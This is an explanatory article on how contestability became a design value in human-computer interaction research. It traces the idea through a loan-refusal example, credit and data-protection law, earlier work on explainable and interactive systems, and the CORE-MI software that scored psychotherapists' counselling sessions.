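# How contestability became a design value in human-computer interaction research

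## What does it mean to make contestability a design value?

A system is contestable if people can challenge its outputs, and possibly its workings, with some prospect of changing them. Law has long allowed such challenges through appeals and hearings, but the idea is recent in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers. In *Designing contestability* (2017), Hirsch, Merced and colleagues described software that assessed psychotherapists, and proposed contestability as a new principle for designing systems that evaluate human behaviour. Over the next two years, a small group of researchers in design, computing and law extended the principle to other professions and to people scored by software they never use.

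Part of that discussion took place in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the branch of HCI concerned with computing in groups and organisations. *Workshops* (2019), the programme for that year's meeting in Austin of the branch's main conference, also called CSCW, illustrates the range of its research, which includes volunteers who moderate online communities, on-demand workers who share no workplace, and clinicians whose routines change when AI is introduced. Researchers in this branch tend to study how people organise work around a machine as much as the machine itself. If a tool scores employees, they would ask how accurate it is, which manager reads the score, and how the employee can respond.

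A design value is a quality, such as privacy or accessibility, that designers aim to build into a system from the start. For example, a blind person who browses social media with a screen reader relies on someone to write a description of each picture. Designers who value accessibility make writing that description an ordinary step in posting a picture, instead of waiting for complaints and repairing posts one by one. They accept the drawbacks, including a little extra work for everyone who posts.

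To call contestability a design value is to claim that a person's ability to challenge an output depends heavily on choices about screens, records and data that designers make long before anyone has a complaint. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) contrasts legal scholars, who have proposed a right to contest, with HCI and CSCW researchers, who have concentrated on making systems contestable by design. Both are needed, since a right does little for someone who has no practical means of using it.

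### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank runs her income, debts and payment history through a model, which estimates how likely she is to repay, and the bank turns her down. She is the decision subject, the person a decision is about, who may never use the system that made or shaped it. The system's user, if it has one, is the loan officer.

A decision is fully automated if the bank's computer issues the refusal and nobody reviews it first. If a loan officer sees the estimate and then decides, the software is a decision-support system, which gives a person a prediction or recommendation but formally leaves the decision to them. The officer is then a "human in the loop", someone who reviews, approves or can override a machine's output. US medical-device law sets a higher standard than a formal role. *Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli 2020), a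 chapter on software in the professions, describes how Congress exempted clinical decision-support software from device rules on condition that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

European law has also had to address how much the loan officer really decides. SCHUFA, a German company, sells banks scores that predict whether a person will repay. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision when banks give it a determining role in granting credit, according to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). On that reasoning, a loan officer's signature alone does not make an automated refusal a human decision.

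The loan officer may be a real safeguard, but her presence doesn't necessarily make things easier for the applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), a philosophical treatment of the concept, sets aside decisions that a human makes with a model's advice. It does so for simplicity, because a person who wants to contest such a decision must also work out how the human used the advice.

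### Seeing, understanding and disputing

Transparency means openness about a system's existence, rules, data or outputs, and a system can be open about one of these and closed about the others. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli illustrate this with US statutes. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to announce that a record-keeping system exists. The Freedom of Information Act lets people ask for documents that reveal how a government system works. Credit law entitles rejected applicants to the key reasons for the decision.

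An American in our applicant's position would therefore learn a fair amount about her own case. In most cases the lender must send her a notice that either explains the refusal or tells her how to get the specific reasons, according to the US government guide *I was denied credit. What information am I entitled to?* If a credit report played a part, the lender must also name the agency that provided it and tell her about her right to a free copy and to dispute its accuracy or completeness. She would learn much less about how the score was calculated from the data. *The Scored Society*, a law article on automated scoring, criticizes credit law for focusing on credit history and neglecting how scores are derived.

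Explainability is a system's capacity to give people understandable reasons for its outputs. It differs from transparency because full disclosure may not help a person understand an output. This difference was central to an Austrian case in which a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. According to the European court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an understandable description of which personal data Dun & Bradstreet Austria used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Our applicant, for example, might be told that she would have got the loan with €3,000 less debt.

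According to the court, the purpose of the explanation was to let the customer understand the decision and challenge it. Researchers also commonly treat explanation as a step towards contestation. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI and found that the two terms mean different things in technical, legal and organisational settings. In their working account, explanations give a decision subject the information she needs to contest a decision through some mechanism of redress. That mechanism is easy to overlook, but without it our applicant may understand why the bank refused her and know that the reason is false, yet have no way to challenge the refusal.

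She might also misjudge what kind of help she needs. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) separate contestability from recourse in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal as correct and looks for a way to change her situation, for instance by paying off other debts before she applies again. She contests the refusal if she thinks it might have been wrong.

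Their definitions pin down what "wrong" can mean. In slightly simplified notation, let *x* stand for the applicant's true circumstances and *x′* for the version in the bank's file. Let *p* be the true probability of repayment for someone in given circumstances, *q* the model's estimate of that probability, and *t* the threshold above which the bank is willing to lend. The bank actually lends when

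*q*(*x′*) > *t*,

whereas by its own standard it ought to lend when

*p*(*x*) > *t*.

Suppose the bank's threshold is 0.90 and the applicant's true probability of repaying is 0.93. Her file still lists a debt that she cleared last year, so the model estimates 0.84 and the bank refuses her. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a refusal epistemically contestable, because the bank has misjudged what the facts about her warrant. They call a refusal normatively contestable if the applicant would in fact have repaid. If someone with a true probability of 0.60 is among the many who would repay, refusing them is normatively contestable but not epistemically contestable, because the bank correctly judged that they fell below its threshold.

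On these terms, three kinds of evidence would give the bank reason to reverse its decision. The applicant could show that an entry in her file is false. She could present information the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, if it is strong enough to overturn the prediction. Or she could show that other, equally well-supported models give conflicting predictions about her. None of this evidence challenges the bank's own standards. Someone who thinks 0.90 is too strict, or that a bank should not count a person's neighbourhood against her, is objecting to how the system works, and the definition of contestability at the start of this section also covers that kind of objection.

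### An appeal beside the system, or a challenge inside it

Now imagine two banks that both want to treat the applicant fairly. At the first, the refusal letter includes a phone number. She calls, fills in a form, and some weeks later a second officer opens the same screen and sees the same 0.84. If the officer believes her about the cleared debt, she gets the loan. But the false entry may well stay in the file, and nobody tells the people who maintain the model about it.

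At the second bank, the officer's screen lists the records behind the estimate, with the source and date of each and roughly how much it counted. The applicant, sitting across the desk, spots the old debt. The officer marks the entry as disputed, attaches the receipt and runs the estimate again. The software keeps both results and the officer's note on why she departed from the first. At the end of the quarter, someone goes through the disputed entries and notices that one data supplier regularly reports closed debts late.

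Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli argue that an approach that relies on explanations treats challenges as "out-of-band activities", meaning appeals and the handling of exceptions. A contestable system allows questioning during ordinary use, and its designers can learn from the answers. The second bank would struggle to add this later. If its engineers had not kept the source of each record, the officer would have nothing to trace, and if the software could not accept a correction, spotting the error would do little good. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli acknowledge that contestable design remains a research agenda without a settled set of techniques.

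The second bank still needs the first bank's telephone number, because an officer may refuse to mark the entry or may be the problem. It is also unclear whom the better screen is for, since the applicant in the example benefits only because the officer lets her look. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, distinguish "designing for contestability", which means building tools that let expert users explore a model and give it feedback, from "designing for contestation", which means giving decision subjects the means to appeal. They note that the latter may require no interactive software, since for some decisions it would be inappropriate for the subject to engage with the system directly.

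Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli define contestability more broadly. In their view, a system designed for contestability would protect people's ability to challenge particular outcomes and also give users, designers and decision subjects a part in shaping how it performs. Under the narrower definition, a bank could call its system contestable if it equipped its loan officers well, even if refused applicants were no better off.

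### Why the matter became pressing around 2016 and 2017

By then, people were familiar with machine-learned predictions from services that recommend films and products. A viewer can contest a bad film recommendation by ignoring it, and loses an evening at most by following it. Mistakes matter far more in the settings Hirsch and colleagues considered, where life, livelihood and wellbeing are at stake.

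The best-known example of algorithms displacing human judgement comes from the courts. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of risk scores in criminal sentencing, which Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli cite as evidence of this shift. They also describe clinical models that predict whether a patient has pneumonia or will be back in hospital within thirty days.

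Workers have struggled to contest algorithmic decisions even when no machine learning was involved. Houston's school district evaluated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical method for predicting academic growth, and ended some of their contracts based on the results. Twelve teachers and their union sued. According to Lyons and colleagues, they successfully argued in the 2017 case that the district had violated their right to due process, because the company behind EVAAS treated its source code and methodology as trade secrets and the teachers could not meaningfully challenge the decisions that affected them.

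Machine learning added problems that a court order to disclose would not solve. Engineers wrote the rules for older expert systems, and a professional could read and criticise them. A learned model derives its rules from data, often in a form that nobody can inspect directly. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli point out that it may also treat the same person differently at different times.

Meanwhile, the European Union adopted the GDPR, its data-protection law, in April 2016. Article 22(3) gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions and to obtain human intervention, but it does not describe the interface, record or procedure for doing so, which somebody would have to design to make the right usable.

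### Timeline

- June 2017: Hirsch and colleagues publish their paper on CORE-MI, the tool that scored recorded counselling sessions.
- 2017: Kristen Vaccaro and Karrie Karahalios present a workshop paper on algorithmic appeals.
- 2018 and 2019: Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan write on contestability for professionals, including a version of *Shaping Our Tools* dated July 2019.
- 9 November 2019: CSCW hosts a workshop on contestability in Austin, for which Vaccaro, Karahalios and colleagues publish *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems* (2019).

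## What had earlier research offered, and what was missing?

Hirsch and colleagues drew on earlier work about software that acts on a user's behalf, ways of explaining such software, and the effects of technology on relationships between people. Most of the systems in that literature served the person who used them, so when a system made a mistake, both the user and the designers wanted it to improve. The loan applicant in the previous section has a harder task, because the model serves the bank and she must persuade someone there that its assessment of her is wrong.

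### Correcting an assistant

In the late 1990s, HCI researchers disagreed about how much software should do without being asked. Some were building agents that sense what a user is doing and act on it. Others preferred to improve direct manipulation, in which users open, move and edit things themselves. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed combining the two. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step towards the user's goal.

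His example was LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. If a friend had suggested lunch the following week, it might open her calendar to that week or draft an appointment, which she could edit, save or dismiss.

Horvitz treated the choice between acting and waiting as a problem in decision theory. In slightly simplified notation, let *p* be the probability that the user wants help, given the text of the message. Let *b* be how much she gains if LookOut helps when she wants it to, and *c* how much she loses if it interrupts when she doesn't. Acting is the better bet when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, so LookOut should act once *p* passes the threshold

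*p*\* = *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If wanted help does three times as much good as an interruption does harm, the threshold for acting is a 0.25 probability that the user wants help. If the user is absorbed in another task and an interruption does as much harm as help does good, the threshold rises to 0.5. Horvitz also let the software ask her first when the probability was high enough to justify a question but too low to justify action.

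LookOut's users could enter their own values for these outcomes or set the thresholds directly. The bank in our example also compares a probability with a threshold, but it chose 0.90 based on its own losses. A wrongful refusal seriously harms the applicant, and the bank doesn't have to include her loss in the calculation.

Interactive machine learning went further and let users change the model itself. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) reviewed this research and contrasted it with the usual practice, in which specialists build a model, show it to subject experts, and then leave to revise it. For example, one group of biochemists would complain that two proteins did not belong in the same cluster, then wait until the next meeting to see a new version. In interactive machine learning, the model updates immediately after each correction, and each update is small.

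Some of these systems closely resemble contestable ones. Todd Kulesza and colleagues let users ask a text classifier why it had put an item under one topic rather than another. The answer might be a bar graph showing that the classifier linked the word "job" more strongly with news than with résumés, and users who disagreed could adjust the bars. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but all of them had difficulty, partly because there were thousands of words to choose from and partly because changing one word could alter predictions about seemingly unrelated items. A right to correct a model's reasoning may therefore be hard to use even when the interface fully supports it.

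Amershi and colleagues also describe ManiMatrix, a tool that let novices specify which errors they minded most and then adjusted the classifier's decision boundaries to match. Someone sorting email, for instance, would usually rather see some spam than lose a genuine message. Non-experts can evidently adjust the kind of threshold that the loan applicant might object to. It is harder to decide whose preferences should count when the bank and the applicant disagree.

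Users of these systems also didn't have to convince anyone. On the film site MovieLens, researchers tested a feature that let people answer a recommendation with "like this, but less violent", and 89 percent of participants liked it. The site could accept such a correction without checking it because users were the authority on their own taste. A loan applicant who says she has cleared a debt may be right, but she benefits from saying so, so someone has to check her claim.

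The review includes one case in which a machine's output showed something about the quality of a person's work. While training software to recognise her gestures, a professional cellist discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. She was free to act on that or ignore it. If an orchestra had used the same readings to decide which players to keep, she would have needed a way to argue that the software had misread her.

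### Seeing what the system is doing

Other researchers focused on helping people understand a system before they tried to control it. Kristina Höök, whom Hirsch and colleagues cite, used the metaphor of a "black box inside a glass box", which du Boulay, O'Shea and Monk had introduced in a 1981 paper on teaching computing concepts to novices. The designer hides the low-level workings, which would only confuse people, and surrounds them with a simplified account people can follow.

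Malin Bladh and Kristina Höök, in *Satisfying User Needs Through a Combination of Interface Design Techniques* (1995), applied the metaphor to a help system for engineers following a large, complicated method for developing telecommunications software. They collected about 60 questions from more than 20 users. Their system let engineers choose between simple, detailed, advanced and telecom-related explanations, and a small picture of a fish showed which kind was in use. An adaptive system would have guessed each engineer's expertise and chosen for them, but Bladh and Höök thought that users reject systems that act on their own in this way. They had only a prototype, and acknowledged that it might not solve the information overload that had prompted the project.

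An engineer who disliked one explanation could ask for another, but if she thought the development method itself was wrong, she would have had to take that up with the people who wrote it. A glass box also shows only what its designer chose to include. Such selectivity is sensible in a help system, but the omitted information may be what matters in a dispute.

Researchers on personalisation came closer to the applicant's problem with the idea of scrutability. *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency*, an article on a computerised office, quotes Judy Kay and colleagues, who argued in 2003 that people should be able to examine the contents of a system's "user model", its stored picture of them. They regarded this as a foundation for user control. The loan applicant would benefit from seeing the bank's picture of her. In the office, however, the system used the model to adapt services to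 the person it described, who had little reason to fear that someone would use it against her.

Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards did worry about other people in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), which discusses context-aware systems. These systems sense such things as location and conversation and respond to them. One system at a Xerox laboratory recorded staff movements without giving any feedback, and Bellotti was surprised to learn that it had been tracking her before she volunteered to use it. They defined intelligibility as a requirement that a system show its users what information it has, how it got that information and what it is doing in response. They used accountability mainly to mean that users should answer to one another, so a system that lets one person look at another's files should reveal who is looking.

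One of Bellotti and Edwards's design principles comes very close to contestability. Users should have control over actions that affect them, whether by the system or by other people, "especially in cases of conflict of interest". Their practical advice is narrower, because it depends on how confidently the system can infer the outcome the user wants. If there is slight doubt, the user needs an easy way to correct the result. If there is serious doubt, she should confirm the action beforehand, and if there is no basis for a guess, she should choose from a list. This advice suits one person with one set of wishes. It fits less well with their own example of a household thermostat, where one occupant may keep turning the heat up while another turns it down. Both occupants can at least reach the dial, whereas an employee usually has no such access to the records her manager sees.

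By the mid-2010s, researchers were taking the same approach to social media. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed Facebook users what the News Feed algorithm had left out of their feeds. More than half of the 40 participants hadn't known that an algorithm selected what they saw. *Shaping Our Tools* cites this study for its lasting effects on how people tried to influence their feeds. It also cites a later paper by Eslami and Karrie Karahalios on "seamful" designs, which deliberately expose how a system works. People can influence the algorithm by learning to click differently, but nobody at the company has to answer them. Karahalios and Kristen Vaccaro, who both worked on the News Feed study, went on to write the 2017 workshop paper on appeals.

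### Power, categories and relationships

The work described so far mostly concerns the interaction between a user and a screen. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent much of her career at Xerox, and Susanne Bødker, a Danish HCI researcher, studied action as something people and machines accomplish together. Suchman's best-known study, published in 1987, followed people struggling with a photocopier that had a built-in help system. The machine could register button presses and little else, so its instructions often didn't fit what the users thought they were doing. Bellotti and Edwards drew on this work to argue that people improvise in ways no system can model.

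Applying this approach to software that scores people means studying the whole setting in which a score is used, including who sees it. The same score can be useful advice if only the employee sees it and a threat if her manager does. Suchman and Bødker gave designers good reasons to study that difference, but they did not specify an interface through which the employee could object.

Suchman also criticised the categories that designers build into software. Her 1994 article "Do Categories Have Politics?" discussed The Coordinator, a messaging program whose users labelled their messages as requests, promises and so on. She argued that such schemes carry an agenda of discipline and control over an organisation's members. Terry Winograd, one of the program's designers, replied that large organisations need some shared categories to coordinate their work. Both had a point. A bank cannot assess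 anyone without deciding what counts as a debt, but an applicant may have good grounds for saying that its category misdescribes her. Suchman's critique explains why the applicant might object, but not how she would do so or who would listen.

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, argued that technologies help shape how people perceive the world and act in it, and that designers should try to anticipate these effects and take responsibility for them. In his best-known example, an ultrasound scan presents a fetus as a possible patient and expectant parents as people with a decision to make. A designer who followed Verbeek would ask early on how a scoring tool might change relations between employees and managers. But designers can fail to predict a tool's effects, and even if they succeed, they may still leave employees with no way to complain.

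One strand of participatory design had already confronted power at work. In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, Bødker and other Scandinavian researchers worked with graphic workers' unions to design computer tools that would preserve their members' skills. This approach gave workers a collective say in a system before it was installed. It is the main exception to the pattern among these traditions, but only a partial one, because a say in the design does not determine what an individual can do later about a particular result.

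Tad Hirsch, the first author of the 2017 paper, wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis at MIT about "contestational design", by which he meant design that promotes a particular agenda in a political dispute. One of its cases was TXTmob, a text-messaging system that he developed with activists for protests at the 2004 Democratic and Republican conventions. The shared author and similar word are weak evidence that this earlier idea influenced contestability. The two also differ, because TXTmob equipped protesters for a struggle with opponents outside the software, whereas contestability concerns the software's own outputs.

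### The missing dispute

Legal scholars had thought harder about how a person challenges an official decision. In "Technological Due Process" (2008), Danielle Citron examined American government agencies that had automated decisions about benefits and other entitlements. She argued, in a passage that *Shaping Our Tools* quotes, that agencies had inadvertently handed rulemaking power to programmers, who altered policy as they put it into code. Officials could not see the rules in the software, so they could not tell when those rules differed from the official ones. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron wanted agencies to keep audit trails that recorded the rules behind each decision, so that people would have something to contest at a hearing.

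HCI researchers seldom designed for anything like that hearing. *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems* (2020) reviews the field's work on scrutability, transparency, explainability, intelligibility and accountability, and organises it around what users want to know. That aim remains worthwhile. *Towards Explainable User Interfaces* (2025) argues that complex applications still leave people asking what just happened and how to do it again, whether or not the software contains AI.

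Once the loan applicant knows about the old debt on her file, she needs a record that the loan officer will accept as genuine. The officer also needs a reason to respond and the authority to change the result. LookOut's user needed none of this, because she could close the window and fill in the calendar herself.

Later researchers kept the older methods and added to them. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) summarises a framework by Kars Alfrink and colleagues that lists five features of contestable AI. Two of them, explanations and interactive control over automated decisions, have clear forerunners in the work of Höök and Horvitz. A third is built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour. The other two, requests for human review and tools that let decision subjects or third parties scrutinise the system, have their closest precedents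 in law, which has long separated the person who complains from the person who decides.

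## How did a tool for grading therapists lead its designers to name contestability?

Tad Hirsch, Kritzia Merced, Shrikanth Narayanan, Zac Imel and David Atkins had to deal with that separation when they built software to grade psychotherapists. Hirsch is a designer, Narayanan is a speech engineer, and Imel and Atkins study psychotherapy. The team's 2017 paper, *Designing contestability*, describes CORE-MI (Counselor Observer Ratings Expert for Motivational Interviewing), which turned a recorded counselling session into a report card for the therapist.

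### Why therapists seldom get feedback

Motivational interviewing is a style of therapy that counsellors often use with people who have drug or alcohol problems. Many of these clients are unsure about changing. The counsellor avoids lecturing and tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change, often by reflecting back what the client has said. If a client says that the court sent her, a simple reflection would be "That's why you're here", and a more complex one would be "This wasn't your choice to be here." Counsellors may give advice, but should ask permission first.

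Therapists tend to lose these skills after training unless they get ongoing feedback. The established way to assess them is behavioural coding, in which a trained listener labels what the therapist does in a recording. The original manual for one widely used scheme, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, is available from CASAA, an addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico. It requires at least three passes through each tape. On the first pass, the coder only listens and rates the interview as a whole, and counts individual behaviours later. A simpler CASAA scheme, the MITI, typically takes one pass, but it merges many behaviours or leaves them uncoded.

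Xiao, Imel and colleagues (2015), in *Rate My Therapist*, cite estimates that human coding takes 85 to 120 minutes for every 20 minutes of recording. Coders also quit, and those who stay tend to drift from the standard they learned. Sessions for drug and alcohol problems in the United States probably number in the millions, so Xiao and colleagues conclude that clinics will never adopt human coding widely. Supervisors rely mostly on what therapists tell them, and therapists may keep quiet about cases that are going badly.

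Human coders also disagree with each other. Dunn, Darnell and colleagues report in *A Glimpse at the Impact of Low Inter-rater Reliability* that agreement between coders is excellent in some published studies and only fair in others. A therapist who disputed a human coder's score might therefore be right too.

The US National Institutes of Health funded the project. According to the abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, the work would "break the reliance on human judgment" in giving therapists feedback. The same entry lists the 2017 paper among the project's publications. By then, Hirsch's team was asking how therapists and supervisors could apply their own judgement to the software's output.

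### From a recording to a report card

*Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of how CORE-MI worked, though it describes a later version, used in a university counselling centre between September 2017 and March 2020. Two microphones hung from the ceiling of each office. The therapist started the recording after both therapist and client had formally consented, and the file went straight to the software.

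Suppose the therapist says, "I recommend that you attend 90 meetings in 90 days." The software first separates speech from silence and background noise. It then sorts the speech into two voices and transcribes both. It identifies which voice is the therapist's by comparing each voice's words with the typical language of therapists and of clients. Finally, it divides the therapist's turns into utterances, each a single thought that may be shorter or longer than a sentence.

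A mistake at an early step can ruin everything that follows, so the software checks each recording before analysing it further. For instance, it rejects recordings shorter than a minute or longer than five hours, and those in which either speaker seems to do less than 10 percent of the talking. When it rejects a recording, the therapist gets an error message instead of a report. Of 5,097 recordings from the counselling centre, 4,268 passed these checks.

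Next, a model assigns a behaviour code to each of the therapist's utterances. The remark about 90 meetings should count as advice without permission. Other codes cover open questions such as "Tell me about your family", closed questions, reflections, support and warnings. A separate model scores the whole session from 1 to 5 on broader qualities, including empathy and collaboration.

The software learned these judgements from human coders. According to Atkins (2018), in *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference of the Society for Implementation Research*, the developers used 1,825 sessions of motivational interviewing, 356 of them coded in detail. *How good is your therapist?*, a 2018 article from Hirsch's employer, Northeastern University, says that the coded sessions yielded 300,000 statements. Software can learn how people talk in therapy from uncoded sessions, but it needs coded ones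 to learn which behaviours experts consider good practice.

The therapist sees the results on a web page. A coloured bar represents the session from start to finish, and pointing at any turn shows its words and, if the therapist was speaking, its code. The page also gives summary scores, which are explained in *It's hard to argue with a computer* (Hirsch, Soma and Merced, 2018). Adherence compares behaviours that fit motivational interviewing, such as reflections and open questions, with those that don't, such as unsolicited advice and confrontation. Empathy reflects the therapist's efforts to understand the client's perspective, and "spirit" reflects how supportive the therapist is.

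An overall fidelity score combines these measures. In the later version, it had six components: empathy, spirit, adherence, the ratio of reflections to questions, the share of questions that were open, and the share of reflections that were complex. A therapist earned one point on each component for basic proficiency or two for advanced competency, up to a total of 12.

### How accurate were the scores?

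The 2015 study tested an earlier prototype on a single score, empathy, using 200 sessions of 20 minutes each. The prototype contained one statistical model of how counsellors talk in high-empathy sessions and another for low-empathy sessions. For an utterance *u*, let *H*(*u*) be the probability of its words under the high-empathy model and *L*(*u*) their probability under the low-empathy model. The utterance then scores

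*H*(*u*) / (*H*(*u*) + *L*(*u*)).

If the words are three times as probable under the high-empathy model as under the low-empathy one, the score is 0.75. The software averaged these scores over the session separately for single words, pairs and triplets, then combined the averages into a final rating. Phrases like "it sounds like" were typical of high-empathy sessions, while "during the past" and "please answer the" were typical of low-empathy ones.

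These ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with those of human coders. When the software only had to sort sessions into high and low empathy, it agreed with the coders 82 percent of the time. Labeling every session high would have been right 60.5 percent of the time, and individual human coders matched the consensus in 89.9 percent of cases. The software did well given that its transcripts had an average error rate of 44.6 percent. Its score pools evidence from hundreds of phrases, so it can tolerate many transcription errors.

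However, the test was easier than use in a working clinic would be because, as Flemotomos and colleagues point out, the sessions came from the two extremes of the scale. The high group averaged 5.9 out of 7 and the low group 2.2. The test left out therapists in the middle, who might have the most reason to dispute which side of a cutoff they fall on.

The software also erred more often in the therapists' favor. The published rates imply that it wrongly marked down about 10 of the 121 high-empathy sessions and wrongly passed about 26 of the 79 low-empathy ones. If therapists could have appealed, they would have had a reason to contest the first kind of error but would probably have said nothing about the second.

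By 2018 Northeastern University was reporting "about 90 percent accuracy" compared with a human expert, without specifying which judgements the figure covered. In the 2021 evaluation, the software's performance varied widely across types of judgement. It identified open questions well, with F1 scores of about 0.8 on two sets of sessions. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses real cases or raises false alarms.) For the group of codes for non-adherent behaviour, the scores were only 0.16 and 0.27, the worst of the nine groups, even though the software was working from human transcripts. Human coders agreed with each other reasonably well on that group. Flemotomos and colleagues partly blame a shortage of examples and suggest that the words alone may not contain enough information.

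A therapist would probably care most about those codes because they record her mistakes, and this evidence would have given her good reason to check them.

### Incentives, legibility and contestation

In their 2015 study, Xiao and colleagues had already asked what therapists and administrators should do if the software rated a session low and an expert rated it high. They answered that humans should stay in the loop and that nobody should use the feedback to punish therapists. They also pointed out that most therapists received no evaluation at all, so an imperfect tool might still be an improvement. But they expected employers to use such systems as one part of judging therapists overall. Once that happens, a low score can harm a therapist even if nobody means to punish them, and the therapist needs a way to answer it.

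The 2017 paper turned this into a problem for designers, and divided it into incentives, legibility and contestation.

People who use an evaluation may have different incentives. A therapist whose job depends on her score benefits from a higher one, whether or not it is more accurate. She might learn to begin every other sentence with "it sounds like" to raise it. Her manager may want a quick way to compare staff, and an insurer may want a reason not to pay. Feedback from any of them could make the software worse, so designers can't treat every correction as new training data, the way much earlier work on interactive machine learning did.

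The 2017 paper uses "legibility" to mean how well users can understand a system's behaviour, whether or not they can see its inner mechanism. A therapist needs to know what an adherence score counts and which of her remarks lowered it, but she doesn't need to understand the mathematics of speech recognition. The prototype had poor legibility. Xiao and colleagues conceded that its many processing steps would make it hard for a person to trace the cause of a wrong empathy score. In about a quarter of their sessions, the software could not identify which voice was the counsellor's and treated everything both people said as the counsellor's words. Someone reading the transcript would notice this error immediately, but someone who saw only the score would not.

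Contestation means challenging a particular output, and the paper distinguished between correcting an error and arguing a case. If the software transcribes "I can't" as "I can", the therapist may only need a button to fix the transcript. To argue a case, she may have to persuade a supervisor that she handled a session well despite a low score, or persuade an insurer that she delivered the treatment it is paying for. Like the loan applicant, she then needs evidence they will accept, and they need the authority to act on it.

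Unlike the loan applicant, the therapist uses the tool that judges her, so she can open the report, listen to the recording and read the codes. Once a manager or an insurer also starts using the report, she may have no say in how they read it.

### When the software is right and the score is still unfair

Take an invented example. CORE-MI codes a session and finds 18 adherent behaviours and 6 non-adherent ones. If adherence is the adherent share of the total, the therapist scores

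18 / (18 + 6) = 75 percent.

The client had arrived drunk and was planning to drive home. Four of the six non-adherent behaviours were firm advice about that, such as "You need to leave your car here tonight." The therapist didn't ask permission to give this advice, and few supervisors would want her to have done so. If her supervisor sets those four aside, the score becomes

18 / (18 + 2) = 90 percent.

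The MITI benchmarks at the time set beginning proficiency at 90 percent, so the therapist goes from failing that standard to meeting it. If CORE-MI used the same cut-off, she would also gain a point on the 12-point fidelity score.

The software had worked correctly. The transcript was accurate and the four remarks were advice given without permission, so a better speech recogniser or a larger training set would have produced the same 75 percent. Contesting the score required context that only the therapist had. She was in a similar position to the loan applicant, who had a signed contract for a better-paid job that the bank's model had not taken into account.

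Her supervisor still has to decide whether to believe her. A therapist who likes telling people what to do could also say that the client was drunk, and the recording might not show whether that was true. The supervisor also has to decide how a successful challenge should change the score. Counting the four remarks as good practice, instead of leaving them out, would give 22 out of 24, or about 92 percent. Software that only lets users relabel an utterance offers no good way to leave it out, so whoever designs the screen has to anticipate this kind of dispute.

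The example also fits poorly with a definition that later researchers took from the team. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* credits the team with describing contestability as "humans challenging machine predictions". The therapist accepts the software's predictions about her four remarks but challenges the conclusion that she did her job badly.

### Four strategies

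The 2017 paper tentatively proposed four strategies for designers. The team had not tested whether any of them helped therapists challenge a score.

One recommendation was to introduce the software in phases, starting with expert users. Experienced therapists can recognise a wrong code, and if little depends on the scores yet, they have less reason to distort their feedback. The developers can then improve the model before it reaches novices, who may not know enough to disagree. The university counselling centre followed this advice only in part, because its therapists included trainees as well as licensed staff. However, the developers did adapt and test the software using 188 sessions from the centre, which people had transcribed and coded by hand.

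Expert feedback is a limited remedy. When two or three coders rated the same 14 sessions from the counselling centre, they agreed very closely on what counted as an open question but poorly on what counted as a simple reflection. A developer who accepts one expert's correction on a disputed code may just be adopting that expert's preference.

The team also wanted therapists to be able to trace a score down to the transcript. Flemotomos and colleagues considered predicting behaviour codes directly from sound, but they chose a chain of separate steps, partly because it produces a transcript in which a therapist can see how each code relates to her words. The drawback is that errors pass from one step to the next.

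Even so, some scores were easier to trace than others. A therapist who doubted her adherence score could look up the behaviours behind it. Her empathy score came from a separate model that used the words and phrases of both speakers across the whole session, so there was no list of empathetic remarks for her to dispute. The 12-point fidelity score combined both kinds of measure.

Tracing a score can also expose a questionable category. The human coding scheme distinguishes advice given with permission from advice given without it. Some codes were too rare for the software to learn, so the 2021 version merged them into larger groups and put both kinds of advice in the group for non-adherent behaviour. Yet the same paper gives advice with permission as an example of good technique. A therapist who had asked first could reasonably have objected to the grouping, but only if she could find out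 about it.

Another proposal was to train therapists and supervisors. Supervisors need training because a therapist can't successfully dispute a score with a supervisor who takes every score at face value. Flemotomos and colleagues later repeated the point, warning that new therapists may be drawn to machine learning without fully understanding how it produces their scores. An insurer's staff would need the same training, but a clinic cannot make them take it.

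Finally, the team wanted the software to record disagreements and its operators to monitor the results for aggregate bias, meaning errors that consistently disadvantage some group. If the speech recogniser handles a certain accent badly, each therapist with that accent may notice a few odd lines in a transcript and dismiss them. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares complaints and scores across many therapists. The 2015 study made one such comparison and found that speech recognition accuracy did not differ significantly by the counsellor's ethnicity, gender or age. However, some of the groups were very small, and accurate transcription does not guarantee a fair empathy score.

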